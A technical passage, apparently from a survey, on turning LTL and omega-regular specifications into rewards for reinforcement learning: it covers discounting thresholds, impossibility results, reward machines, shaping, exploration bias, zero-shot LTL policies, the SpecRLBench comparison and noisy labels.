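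Hahn and colleagues refuted this claim with two small examples. In one, a robot starts in a corner of a square of four cells. The formula asks it to settle in either of the two neighbouring corners and never enter the opposite one. The action "rest" leaves the robot where it is, and "go" moves it along its row with probability p and along its column with probability 1 − p. Going once and then resting satisfies the formula with certainty.

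The Rabin automaton, however, has a separate pair for each good corner, so each reward function gives reward in only one of them. A robot that lands in the other good corner gains nothing by staying there, so it moves again and may end up in the forbidden corner. For p = 1/2, the reward-maximising policy satisfies the formula with probability 2/3, whichever pair the designer chooses.

The other example has a single pair with an empty B, so there are no penalties and no choice between pairs. The policy with the highest average reward still takes an action that may fail to satisfy the formula, even though another action satisfies it with certainty. The risky action has the higher average because, when it succeeds, the robot makes rewarded accepting transitions more often.

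In 2018, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA). *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) summarises their reward as a fixed positive amount whenever the agent reaches an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Using an LDBA removes the need to choose a Rabin pair, but the reward still depends on how often the agent visits accepting states, so it can still favour the wrong policy.

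### A coin toss at every accepting transition

Hahn and colleagues also use an LDBA, but they change the MDP so that frequent acceptance brings no advantage. They add a goal state that the agent can never leave. Every accepting transition leads to the goal with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before, where ζ is between 0 and 1 and usually close to 1. The agent's only aim is to reach the goal. A simulator can implement this by tossing a biased coin at each accepting transition, which requires no knowledge of the transition probabilities.

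A run that would accept infinitely often gets a new toss each time, so it reaches the goal with probability 1. A run that would accept only finitely often gets finitely many tosses and may reach the goal by luck. This luck is the only source of error. For a memoryless policy on the product, let a be its satisfaction probability, p(ζ) its probability of reaching the goal, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the original run enters a region that it never leaves. Then

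a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ) f.

There are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a positive gap δ between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Let f_max be the largest f of any such policy. Once (1 − ζ) f_max is smaller than δ, a worse policy can't, by luck, have a higher probability of reaching the goal than the best one. This proves the theorem that there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every ζ above it, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching the goal also maximises the satisfaction probability.

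The threshold depends on f_max and δ, and both depend on the unknown transition probabilities. For example, suppose a robot has two options. It can enter a safe region where it accepts for ever, which works with probability 0.9, or it can use a machine that accepts at every step but has a small chance of breaking for good each time. The machine is certain to break eventually, so its true satisfaction probability is 0. If it breaks with probability ε at each use, its probability of reaching the goal is (1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ + ζε):

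| ζ | Score if ε is 1 in 1,000 | Score if ε is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 0.9999 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 0.99999 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 0.999999 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

The safe region scores 0.9 for every ζ. It ranks above the machine only if ζ exceeds about 0.991 when ε is one in a thousand, or about 0.99999 when ε is one in a million. For any ζ the designer picks, a reliable enough machine will outscore the safe region, and the robot will wrongly choose the machine.

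An important exception is that every ζ between 0 and 1 works if some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. A policy reaches the goal with probability 1 only if it never enters a region without accepting transitions, and such a policy also satisfies the specification with probability 1.

In practice, even this case can require a large ζ. Hahn and colleagues tested a model with a single decision between two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions all along it but ends in a region without any. The second has none along the way but ends in an accepting region. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. When ζ was close to 0, Q-learning estimated the same value for both chains, and the resulting policy, which mixed the two, had a satisfaction probability of 0.5. As ζ approached 1, this probability jumped to the correct value of 1. The estimate for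 the first chain reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

They also report the correct maximum probability for all 21 of their test models, and a model checker with access to the transition probabilities confirmed these values. The maximum is 1 in 19 of the models, so the threshold matters in theory for only the other two.

### Two discount factors

In 2020 Bozkurt and colleagues obtained a similar theorem without adding a goal state. They use two discount factors, γ_B for accepting states and γ for all others, with γ much closer to 1. In an accepting state, the agent earns 1 − γ_B, and everything that follows is worth γ_B times as much. In any other state it earns 0, and everything that follows is worth γ times as much. If G is the total from the current state and G′ the total from the next one, then

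- G = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B G′ in an accepting state
- G = γ G′ in any other state.

A run that stays in accepting states forever earns a total reward of exactly 1. In the earlier comparison, with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the policy that accepts every ten steps scores 0.991. The policy that, with probability 0.5, accepts at every step scores 0.5, so the two policies are now ranked correctly.

If γ were exactly 1, the equations for G would also give the probability of reaching the goal in the coin-toss method with ζ = γ_B. Here the agent gets the average value of the toss at every accepting state instead of an occasional win, so it receives rewards more often. Keeping γ below 1 ensures that the Bellman equation has a single solution, to which Q-learning converges.

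By the theorem, the expected total of any memoryless policy on the product approaches its satisfaction probability as γ and γ_B both approach 1, provided that γ_B does so more slowly, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0. This condition keeps the wait between accepting states from reducing the total. In a loop that visits one accepting state every n steps, the total is (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γ^(n−1)). With the same two discount factors, it is 0.991 for n = 10 but only 0.50 for n = 1,000, although the robot satisfies the specification with certainty in both cases.

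So for every γ above some threshold, the reward-maximising policy also maximises the satisfaction probability. The threshold again depends on the unknown MDP, because the error in every score must be less than half the smallest difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies. That difference is unknown, and so are the times between accepting states and the time a run takes to settle.

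Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme with γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 and 100,000 episodes of Q-learning. In a grid of 20 cells, a robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. It must settle in one of several safe cells without entering an unsafe one. From one corner, the shortest route to a safe cell carries a 0.2 risk of entering an unsafe cell, and the learned policy takes a longer route with no such risk. In two cells where the true probability is 0.8, the estimates were 0.79 and 0.81.

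The other test was an endless task in which a robot must repeatedly check on a baby and return to its charger, call an adult if it wakes the baby, and stay out of a danger zone. The automaton has 47 states and the product has 940, and the learned policy follows the prescribed rounds. The chosen discount factors worked on these two small grids, but a designer can't tell in advance whether they will work in a new environment.

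### Why no discounted reward works for every MDP

Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward can avoid these thresholds if the MDP stays unchanged, even for the simple task of reaching a goal. Their theorem covers rewards that depend on the whole history, so adding memory doesn't help.

The proof compares two actions. Suppose one leads straight to the goal and the other leads to a waiting state that the agent never leaves. Under any correct reward, the direct action must have a higher discounted value, by some margin. Now suppose the probabilities change slightly, so that the direct action fails with a small probability and the agent has a tiny chance at each step of moving from the waiting state to the goal. Waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1, so it is the better choice. But if the chance of leaving is small enough, the agent will almost certainly wait so long that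 discounting makes everything afterwards negligible. The direct action therefore still has the higher discounted value. The designer can't adjust the reward to the new probabilities, because they are unknown.

The ζ construction avoids this theorem by changing the MDP. To cover such cases, Alur and colleagues define a sampling-based reduction, which turns an MDP and a specification into a new MDP and a new objective. The reduction may add states, memory and coin tosses, as long as a program can simulate the new MDP using only a simulator of the old one. They call a reduction robust if for every ε > 0 there is an ε′ > 0 such that any policy within ε′ of optimal for the new objective in the new MDP yields a policy within ε of optimal for the specification in the old one. This matters because learning algorithms usually find only near-optimal policies.

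Safety specifications such as "always b" provably have no robust reduction to discounted rewards, and neither do reachability specifications. This is because a small enough change in the MDP's transition probabilities changes a discounted total only slightly, since rewards late in the run count for little, but it can change the probability of satisfying the specification by a large amount.

For example, suppose an agent can stay in a room or leave it. In one MDP, staying is always safe and leaving always ends in harm. In a second MDP, each step in the room causes harm with probability δ, and leaving leads to permanent safety with probability δ. However small δ > 0 is, staying forever satisfies the specification with probability 1 in the first MDP and 0 in the second. The best policy in the second MDP is to leave at once, which succeeds with probability δ but never succeeds in the first MDP.

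Suppose a robust reduction existed. Because it cannot depend on the transition probabilities, it would give both MDPs the same rewards and the same added coin tosses, so the two new MDPs would also differ by at most δ. For small δ, a reward-maximising policy for the second new MDP would then be nearly optimal in the first new MDP and, by robustness, would yield a nearly optimal policy in the first original MDP. But it must also yield an optimal policy in the second original MDP, which means leaving at once. That policy always fails in the first original MDP, so no robust reduction exists.

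The theorem applies to reductions in which each step of the new MDP uses at most a fixed number of steps of the old one. Alur and colleagues leave open the case with no such limit, where simulating a single step might take arbitrarily long. The theorem is consistent with the results on ζ and on two discount factors, because each of those describes a family of reductions with a parameter that the designer has to choose correctly for the unknown MDP.

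### Average rewards and memory

The proofs above depend on discounting, so a natural alternative is the long-run average reward per step. This works for reaching a goal if the agent earns 0 at each step before it reaches the goal and 1 at each step afterwards. A successful run then averages 1 however late it succeeds, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. In the example with two routes, the expected averages are 0.9 and 1.

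In endless tasks, average reward again depends on how often an event occurs. Alur and colleagues show that for "b infinitely often", no finite reward machine that reads only labels ranks policies correctly under average reward in every MDP. They construct an MDP in which one policy produces b forever, but so rarely that its average reward is almost the same as if b had stopped. Another policy fails with a small probability at the start and otherwise produces b at every step, so it gets a higher average reward despite its lower probability of satisfying the specification. They left open whether a reward machine that also reads states and actions could succeed.

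Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that a specification can be turned into a reward without changing which policy is best. They first show that the reward needs memory. Suppose a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. It can stay where it is or drive to the station and back. A policy that succeeds makes one visit and then stays away for ever, so its average reward is the reward for staying put. A car that never visits the station gets the same average and fails. A reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state can't distinguish the two, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. A reward machine solves the problem by counting visits and giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

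The general construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The machine tracks the state of a deterministic Rabin automaton, and the designer uses the graph of the product to find the end components that satisfy the automaton's acceptance condition. Le and colleagues use accepting end components with exactly one permitted action in each state. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in one of these components, and stops giving reward for good if the agent takes a different action there. An agent that keeps earning reward has to travel through the whole component and therefore satisfies the specification with probability 1. To see why the actions must be restricted, suppose the agent has to visit state 2 again and again, and can either travel between states 1 and 2 or stay in state 1. Both states belong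 to an accepting end component, so if the machine rewarded every action there, the agent could collect full reward while staying in state 1 for ever.

If the possible transitions are also unknown, the machine stores the set of transitions observed so far and computes the components from that set. It may give reward for a component that only appears closed because a rare outcome hasn't occurred yet. But if the agent keeps using the same actions forever, every possible outcome eventually occurs with probability 1. When a new transition appears, the machine recomputes the components and can start giving reward again after an earlier deviation. The errors eventually stop, so they don't affect an average over infinitely many steps.

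This translation preserves optimality for every finite MDP and has no parameter to set. It is also robust, in that a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem for discounted rewards, because a small change in the MDP can cause a jump in average rewards as well as in satisfaction probabilities. The translation moves the difficulty to maximising an average reward.

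Le and colleagues solve that problem by solving a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, they run an existing learning algorithm for discounted rewards with discount factor 1 − 1/k, error tolerance 1/k and failure probability 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. When the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the error is small enough, a near-optimal policy for the discounted reward also has the best possible average reward. So with probability 1 there is a round after which every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. This was the first proof that an algorithm can learn any LTL task in the limit without prior knowledge of the MDP.

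The proof doesn't give a convergence rate. In the example with two routes, the discount factor first exceeds the threshold of 0.993 in round 143, but the robot can't determine this, and it can never determine whether its current policy is already optimal. This is unavoidable without further assumptions, because for most LTL formulas no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a number of samples fixed in advance.

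Another obstacle is the machine's size, which grows exponentially with the number of conceivable transitions because the machine needs a state for every set of transitions that the agent may have observed. The parcel corridor has 16 pairs of cell and automaton state, 2 actions and 4 conceivable next cells, which makes 128 conceivable transitions and 2^128 sets. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more state than the Rabin automaton. The paper's main text describes no implementation or experiments.

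### How the schemes perform

In practice, researchers still use schemes with a parameter and choose its value from experience. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* compares three of these schemes with a new variant of the two-discount scheme. The variant counts visits to accepting states and increases the reward linearly with the count, up to a maximum U, so early visits, which may not lead to more, receive little reward. Without the counter, the variant is the two-discount scheme with γ_B = 1 − U.

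The thesis tests all the schemes with Q-learning on three tasks and computes the exact satisfaction probability of the learned policies with a model checker, averaged over 100 runs:

| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| A grid with a random gate, where the accepting cells that are easiest to find lead to a dead end | The new variant converged fastest, the ζ and two-discount schemes more slowly, and Hasanbeig's scheme not at all |
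| An 8-by-8 frozen lake, where the agent moves as intended only a third of the time and has to keep returning to one of two camps without falling into a hole | The best new variants converged after about 150,000 steps, while the three older schemes had barely begun to after 1.2 million |
| An office with icy patches and a choice between two patrol tasks | The new variants converged fastest, and the ζ scheme needed the most steps |

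Much of the new variants' speed on the lake came from a separate technique that updates the estimates for all automaton states after every step, so the reward rule alone doesn't explain the difference. The gate task is the most informative about the reward because its best satisfaction probability is below 1, so the parameters matter. The new variant found the optimal policy with U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, but not with U = 0.5 or γ = 0.9. Stricter values (U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995) did no harm on this small task.

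The thesis also proposes choosing the parameters by setting U to 1/C, where C is the expected number of accepting states that a run visits before it enters a region where it can never accept again. If the designer knows the number of states and the minimum transition probability p_min, the thesis bounds C by the first divided by the second. This bound looks too low to hold in general. Suppose a robot leaves an accepting starting state for good only after 20 successful moves in a row, each with probability 1/2, and returns to the start after any failure. The model has 21 states, so the bound is 42, but the robot visits the starting state about a million times on average before it leaves for good. A safe U would have to be far smaller than the bound suggests.

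In larger problems, rewards can also be correct but too rare to learn from. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) applies the two-discount reward to simulated robots with continuous states and actions. In one task, a cart has to move the tip of a pole through a sequence of heights, keep its speed within limits and keep returning to a central region. The automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one of these transitions earns a reward. Two standard algorithms were run five times each for 100 million steps. SAC learned nothing useful in any run, and PPO failed in one.

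One remedy replaces each yes-or-no label with a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the robot's state. The automaton's state becomes a list of probabilities, and the reward becomes a smooth function of the robot's actions. Algorithms that use the derivatives of this function scored above 0.8 on the cart task within 20 million steps. On a one-legged hopping robot, they also needed 20 million steps, compared with 100 million for PPO. The same algorithms did much worse with the original reward, so the smooth reward was essential.

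To achieve this speed, the learner needs a simulator that supplies derivatives, which a physical robot doesn't. The smooth labels also add another gap between the reward and the satisfaction probability. The experiments use reward as a stand-in for that probability and don't measure the probability itself. The method's basic model assumes that the current state and action determine the next state, with randomness only in the starting state, so the results provide little evidence about environments where individual actions have random outcomes.

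## How does the automaton help an agent learn faster and take on new tasks?

If the reward arrives only when the whole task is complete, an agent learns nothing until it first succeeds by luck. The automaton can shorten that wait because it lists the stages of the task and the labels that lead from one stage to the next. A standard learning algorithm doesn't use this list, so it treats (2, waiting) and (2, carrying) as unrelated states and the reward as a number from an unknown source.

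### Several updates from one step

The reward machine for the parcel task has the same four states as the automaton. It outputs 1 on the move from carrying to done and 0 on every other move. An agent that has access to the machine, not just its output, can work out what reward any step would have earned at any other stage of the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues use these rewards for counterfactual updates.

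Suppose the robot has no parcel and drives left from cell 2 to cell 1, where the label is {d}. The real transition goes from (2, waiting) to (1, waiting) and earns 0. With a parcel, the same move would have gone from (2, carrying) to (1, done) and earned 1. The learner updates its estimates for both transitions, so the robot learns how to deliver a parcel before it has picked one up.

In general, an environment step from s to s′ under action a yields one update for every automaton state q. Each update uses the transition from (s, q) to (s′, q′), where q′ is the state the automaton reaches from q after reading the label of s′. These transitions occur with the same probabilities as in the product MDP, so Q-learning still converges to the same values.

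Counterfactual updates also carry the reward back to the start sooner. If γ = 0.9 and each update completely replaces the old estimate, ordinary Q-learning learns a value for only the last move on the first delivery, and for the move before it on the second. On the third trip, it learns the value of driving right from (2, waiting), which is 0.81. Counterfactual updates learn this value on the second trip if the robot happened to drive left once before it set out. The number of trips saved grows with the number of stages.

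The method relies on the environment behaving the same way at every stage of the task. If a heavy parcel made the robot slide more often, the environment state would have to include the parcel, and the robot could learn nothing about driving with a parcel from driving without one. When the condition holds, these updates can make learning much faster, and they accounted for much of the fast learning on the frozen lake in the previous section.

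### Rewards for progress

A designer can also reward the agent for moving closer to acceptance. In the parcel automaton, waiting is two moves from done and carrying is one. The designer gives each automaton state a potential Φ, for example 0 for waiting and 0.5 for carrying, and adds

γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)

to the reward whenever the automaton goes from q to q′ (or stays where it is, with q′ = q). Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this type of extra reward, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. In the discounted sum over a run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except −Φ(q₀), where q₀ is the starting state. The total of every policy therefore shifts by the same constant.

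For the parcel robot, done and failed have potential 0 because the run ends there. With γ = 0.9, a three-move run earns 0.45 for the pick-up, −0.05 for the drive back to cell 2, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the delivery. The discounted total is 0.45 − 0.045 + 0.405 = 0.81, the same as without shaping. Shaping gives the robot an early reward for the pick-up and deducts the same discounted amount over the next two moves.

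A flat bonus that is never subtracted later can change the best policy. Suppose the robot can choose between two pick-up points. It always reaches the first, but delivers from there only half the time. It reaches the second with probability 0.6 and then always delivers. The second is better because its overall chance of delivery is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the first. But with a reward of 1 for delivery, a bonus of 0.5 for every pick-up and no discounting, the first scores 1.0 and the second 0.9.

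The bonuses cancel only if the potential is bounded, depends only on the current state of the product, and is 0 wherever a run ends. If training treats a time limit as the end of the run, a robot that is still carrying the parcel keeps its bonus. The theorem also guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, so if discounting already favours a short, risky route, shaping doesn't correct that.

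### Exploring towards the next edge

Reward shaping based on the automaton doesn't guide the agent within a stage. While a robot crosses a large warehouse to the pick-up point, the automaton stays in the waiting state, and every step earns the same reward. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Kantaros and Wang (2024) change how the agent explores and keep the reward as it is.

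Q-learning commonly explores by taking a uniformly random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Kantaros and Wang split ε into two parts, δ_e and δ_b. With probability δ_e the agent still acts at random, and with probability δ_b it takes a "biased" action, which it computes as follows:

1. Before learning starts, the algorithm deletes automaton transitions whose labels can't occur, such as being in two cells at once. It then counts how many moves separate each automaton state from an accepting one.
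2. During learning, it estimates each transition probability as the share of tries that led to that outcome.
3. It finds the automaton states that are one move away and one move closer to acceptance, and the cells whose labels trigger such a move.
4. It treats the estimated MDP as an ordinary graph, blocks cells whose labels would send the automaton elsewhere, and looks for the paths to those target cells with the fewest steps.
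5. Among equally short paths, it picks the one with the highest product of estimated probabilities. The biased action is the one most likely to reach the next cell on that path.

If the agent doesn't know any path yet, the biased action is random. For the parcel robot, the target is cell 3 while the automaton is in the waiting state and cell 1 while it is in the carrying state. A robot that picks left or right with equal probability completes the delivery in three moves with probability 0.9 × (1/2)³, or about 0.11. If it always takes the biased action, the probability is 0.9.

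The path search has the same weakness as planning with determinised outcomes. In an example from the paper, a robot in a corridor can leave by an exit two steps to the right, where each step works with probability 0.7, or by an exit four steps to the left, which it can reach with certainty. The biased action is to go right because that path is shorter. This does less harm than it would in a planner, because the bias affects only the robot's exploration, and its final policy is based on the learned values.

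Kantaros and Wang prove several results about the benefit of the bias. The simplest is that, in a single step, the probability of reaching the next cell on the chosen path rises, compared with uniform exploration at the same ε, by δ_b times the difference between the biased action's success probability and the average over all actions. This is an improvement whenever the estimates pick out a better-than-average action. Another result gives a condition under which the agent is more likely to reach the next automaton state in the fewest possible steps. Because this condition depends on the true transition probabilities, it shows that suitable values of δ_b and δ_e can exist but doesn't give them. None of the results bounds the number of samples or covers the probability of eventually completing the task. The automaton's shortest route may also be hard for the robot to follow, because its length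 counts only automaton moves and ignores the environment.

The experiments use grids of up to 50 by 50 cells, where a move reaches the intended cell with a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. The competitors are uniform exploration and two standard strategies, Boltzmann and UCB1, which use the learned values and, in the case of UCB1, visit counts. Kantaros and Wang computed the exact satisfaction probability of each learned policy, averaged over all starting cells and five runs. On the largest grid, after 15 to 20 minutes of training, the results were:

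| Task | Pairs in the product | Best biased strategy | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three places, partly in order | 17,500 | 0.71 | close to 0 |
| Visit five places | 82,500 | 0.64 | below 0.05 |
| Keep revisiting four places | 40,000 | 0.51 | below 0.2 |
| Complete one of two sets of visits | 160,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

On the smallest grid, the competing methods mostly caught up. The amount of bias also needs tuning. The strongest bias did poorly on the first three tasks in the table, possibly because the agent explored too little of the grid, but did best on the fourth. Accurate estimates mattered less. Freezing them after the first 30 or 100 episodes on the smaller grids changed little, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to reach a neighbouring cell.

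Robots with continuous positions have no finite graph to search. Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Mission-driven Exploration for Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Task Specifications*, train a neural network to suggest the biased action instead. To generate its training data, they divide the floor into 144 cells and simulate each of 23 actions 20 times from sampled positions. They discard actions that are clearly less safe than the best one, then keep the action that brings the robot closest to the goal on average. This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen position, which the usual reset function doesn't allow.

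When all methods had equal training time, the standard algorithm SAC did best on an easy task with three to five obstacles. With 10 to 12 obstacles, the new method succeeded in 72.5% of runs in the training environments and 63% in unseen ones, while every competitor scored almost 0%. In a task that required endless visits, the new method succeeded in 88.3% of runs in the training environments and 42.5% in unseen ones, while the competitors scored 0%. A run counted as a success if it reached accepting automaton states at least twice in 500 steps without violating the specification, so the last result doesn't show that the robot would continue the visits indefinitely.

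### Policies that take the task as input

All these methods learn one task at a time. A new formula produces a new automaton, and what the agent learned for "state 3" of the old automaton is useless for "state 3" of the new one. To carry out formulas it did not see in training, an agent needs a policy whose input describes the current stage in terms that apply to every task.

The task description usually comes from the automaton's edges. A search finds a path from the current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Each edge on the path becomes a subgoal that pairs the labels that take the automaton along the edge with the labels to avoid because they lead elsewhere. In the parcel task, the subgoals are "reach p, avoid h" and then "reach d, avoid h". A network that has learned to handle such pairs can attempt any formula built from the same basic facts.

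DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) gives the network the whole sequence of subgoals, each written as a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue that this causes trouble when a new formula produces a longer sequence than any in training. Their method, GenZ-LTL, gives the network only the current subgoal. It also reduces the sensor data. A robot among coloured zones normally has distance readings for every colour, but GenZ-LTL passes on only two sets of readings, one for the zone to reach and one for the nearest zone to avoid. "Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta" then become the same problem for the network. If the robot doesn't reach a subgoal within a time limit, GenZ-LTL switches to another. This helps when a formula allows either "blue and green" or magenta, but the blue and green zones never overlap,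 so only magenta is achievable.

An agent that considers one subgoal at a time can walk into a dead end that the automaton doesn't show, as when the door locks behind the parcel robot. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a room where all green zones vanish once the robot enters a purple one. On three tasks that require planning around this, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49%, 65% and 51% of runs, while the paper's own method, StructLTL, succeeded in 94%, 94% and 92%.

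StructLTL gives the network a sequence of short Boolean formulas. For example, if there are four basic facts, a to d, and the labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} all lead along the same edge, StructLTL compresses the list to "a and not c". An attention layer then adjusts the representation of the current subgoal based on later ones, giving nearby subgoals more weight. The compression helps with new combinations of facts. After training on conjunctions of at most two facts, StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs on six tasks that needed three facts at once, while DeepLTL succeeded in 4% to 12% on the hardest three. GenZ-LTL has an advantage where its sensor simplification applies. On the five zone tasks without the vanishing-zone problem, its success rates were close to StructLTL's, and it needed fewer steps.

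*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses subgoals to speed up learning for a single formula. Its network receives the environment state, the automaton state and the list of current subgoals. When the robot misses its goal, the learner relabels the run as if the place the robot reached had been the goal, so failed runs also produce rewards.

### What the methods do about things to avoid

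A violation counts as 0 in the satisfaction probability, like any other failure. The learning methods weigh violations in other ways, which matters when actions have random outcomes.

StructLTL gives the agent a reward of +1 for completing a sequence and −1 for meeting a label it should avoid. Ignoring discounting, the value of a plan is its probability of success minus its probability of violation. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise runs out of time scores 0.6, while one that succeeds with probability 0.75 and otherwise violates the specification scores 0.5. StructLTL would choose the first plan, although the second is more likely to succeed.

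GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a hard constraint. It learns a second value function for the worst violation along a run, and requires this value to show no violation from any state where some policy can stay safe. Applied literally, this rule would stop the parcel robot from ever fetching the parcel, because driving left forever is safe, while every trip to cell 3 risks a slide. The satisfaction probability would then be 0 instead of 0.9. In practice, training applies the constraint to averages over sampled steps, which makes it less strict.

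Manganaris and colleagues allow an action only if the expected value of the lowest safety margin along the run is above a limit, normally 0. If a safe run has a margin of +1 and an unsafe run −1, the drive from cell 2 has an expected margin of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and is allowed. But an action that leads to an unsafe run 40% of the time is also allowed, with an expected margin of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a positive expected margin doesn't mean the risk is small.

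### SpecRLBench

SpecRLBench, a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, compares five methods under the same conditions. It has 19 environment variants, including a grid of letters, a floor with coloured zones and a seven-joint robot arm. On the floor with zones, the robot can be a simple point, a car or a four-legged walker, with distance sensors or a camera. The zones can also move. The positions of the letters and zones change in every episode.

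The comparison includes DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and three other methods. LTL2Action feeds the network a graph of the part of the formula still to be satisfied. RAD-embeddings uses a pre-trained numerical summary of a DFA. GCRL-LTL searches the automaton for a sequence of subgoals and passes them to a goal-reaching policy. Each method was trained for 15 million steps. The table gives success rates first on formulas like those in training, then on longer, unfamiliar ones.

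| Method | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

The methods differ more in safety on endless tasks. When the robot had to keep visiting two zones while always avoiding two others, GCRL-LTL violated the specification in 46% of runs, DeepLTL in 34% and GenZ-LTL in 4%. These runs were long but finite, so the rates over an endless run could only be higher.

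Performance also fell when the robot was harder to control, when a camera replaced the distance sensors, when the robot could see only part of the grid, and when the zones moved. When several robots had to meet in the same zones, even GenZ-LTL succeeded in only 69% of runs. The policies had trained with one robot and had no way to communicate, so they couldn't handle tasks where one robot must wait for another.

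The same four researchers wrote SpecRLBench and GenZ-LTL, the best-scoring method. The benchmark doesn't include StructLTL, and its standard tasks have nothing like the vanishing green zones, where GenZ-LTL did badly. The benchmark's difficulty comes mainly from new formulas, new layouts and hard control problems. In the letter grid, Guo and colleagues compute the optimal number of steps with Dijkstra's algorithm, which assumes that each move has only one possible outcome. High scores there are weak evidence of how well a method handles tasks where individual actions are risky.

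### When the labels are wrong

Every method so far assumes that the agent reads its labels correctly. A single error can put the automaton in the wrong state for the rest of the run. If the parcel robot's detector wrongly reports p in cell 2, the automaton moves to carrying. When the robot then drives left, the automaton moves to done, although the robot never had a parcel. If the detector misses p in cell 3, the product enters (3, waiting), a pair that can't occur with correct labels and that the robot has learned nothing about. With an error rate of 1% per step, the probability of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%, though some errors are harmless.

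A robot can also learn the wrong behaviour from detector errors during training. Suppose the detector sometimes wrongly reports p in cell 2 but makes no other errors. A robot that shuttles between cells 1 and 2 will eventually get a false pick-up and then a false delivery, so its recorded satisfaction probability is 1. The route that actually completes the task goes through cell 3 and risks sliding, so a learner that maximises the recorded probability will avoid it and never deliver anything.

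One remedy is to replace the automaton's single state with a probability for each state. Suppose the robot is in waiting and has a 10% chance of being at the pick-up point. Its detector fires with probability 0.95 there and 0.05 elsewhere. If the detector fires, Bayes' rule gives

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68.

The robot should therefore assign a probability of 68% to carrying and 32% to waiting. A second, independent reading at the same spot would raise the probability of carrying to about 98%, so under a good policy the robot may stop to check again. But two readings from the same sensor in the same place are often wrong for the same reason, and then the second adds little. The robot also needs to know the detector's error rates, which it may have to estimate.

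### Learning the machine from data

Sometimes nobody can write down the reward machine, and the agent has to infer it from traces whose outcomes are known. Parac and colleagues' three categories of trace (goal, dead-end and incomplete) show how this works for the parcel task:

- {}, {p}, {}, {d} is a goal trace.
- {}, {d} is incomplete.
- {}, {h} is a dead-end trace.

The first two traces both end in {d} but have different outcomes. A machine with only one undecided state can't separate them, so the machine needs separate states for waiting and carrying. The usual approach is to look for the smallest machine that classifies all the traces correctly, which is an NP-hard problem in general. The agent then trains with this machine and infers a new one whenever a run contradicts it.

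An automaton learned from traces can miss a dangerous event that the traces don't include. In the three traces above, the robot never touches the wet floor while carrying a parcel, so an automaton with no edge from the carrying state to failure fits them perfectly. The agent discovers the mistake only if a run happens to include that event and someone reports the outcome correctly.

Wrong labels make inference harder still. If the detector misses the pick-up on a successful trip, the recorded trace is {}, {}, {}, {d}, and it is marked as reaching the goal. A trip without a parcel can produce the same trace with the outcome "incomplete", and no deterministic machine can classify both correctly. In milder cases, a machine that fits the data exactly needs extra states to account for sensor errors. An inference method for noisy data therefore has to tolerate some misclassified traces and balance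 their number against the size of the machine. Parac and colleagues learn a reward machine from noisy traces and then run it on noisy labels.

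## When can success probabilities be added up as edge weights?

Kantaros and Wang measure an agent's progress by counting automaton moves, so an easy subtask counts the same as a nearly impossible one. An agent that knows how often it completes each subtask can do better by looking for the route through the task that is most likely to succeed. Finding that route is an ordinary shortest-path problem if each subtask is a graph edge with a suitable weight.

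### From products to sums

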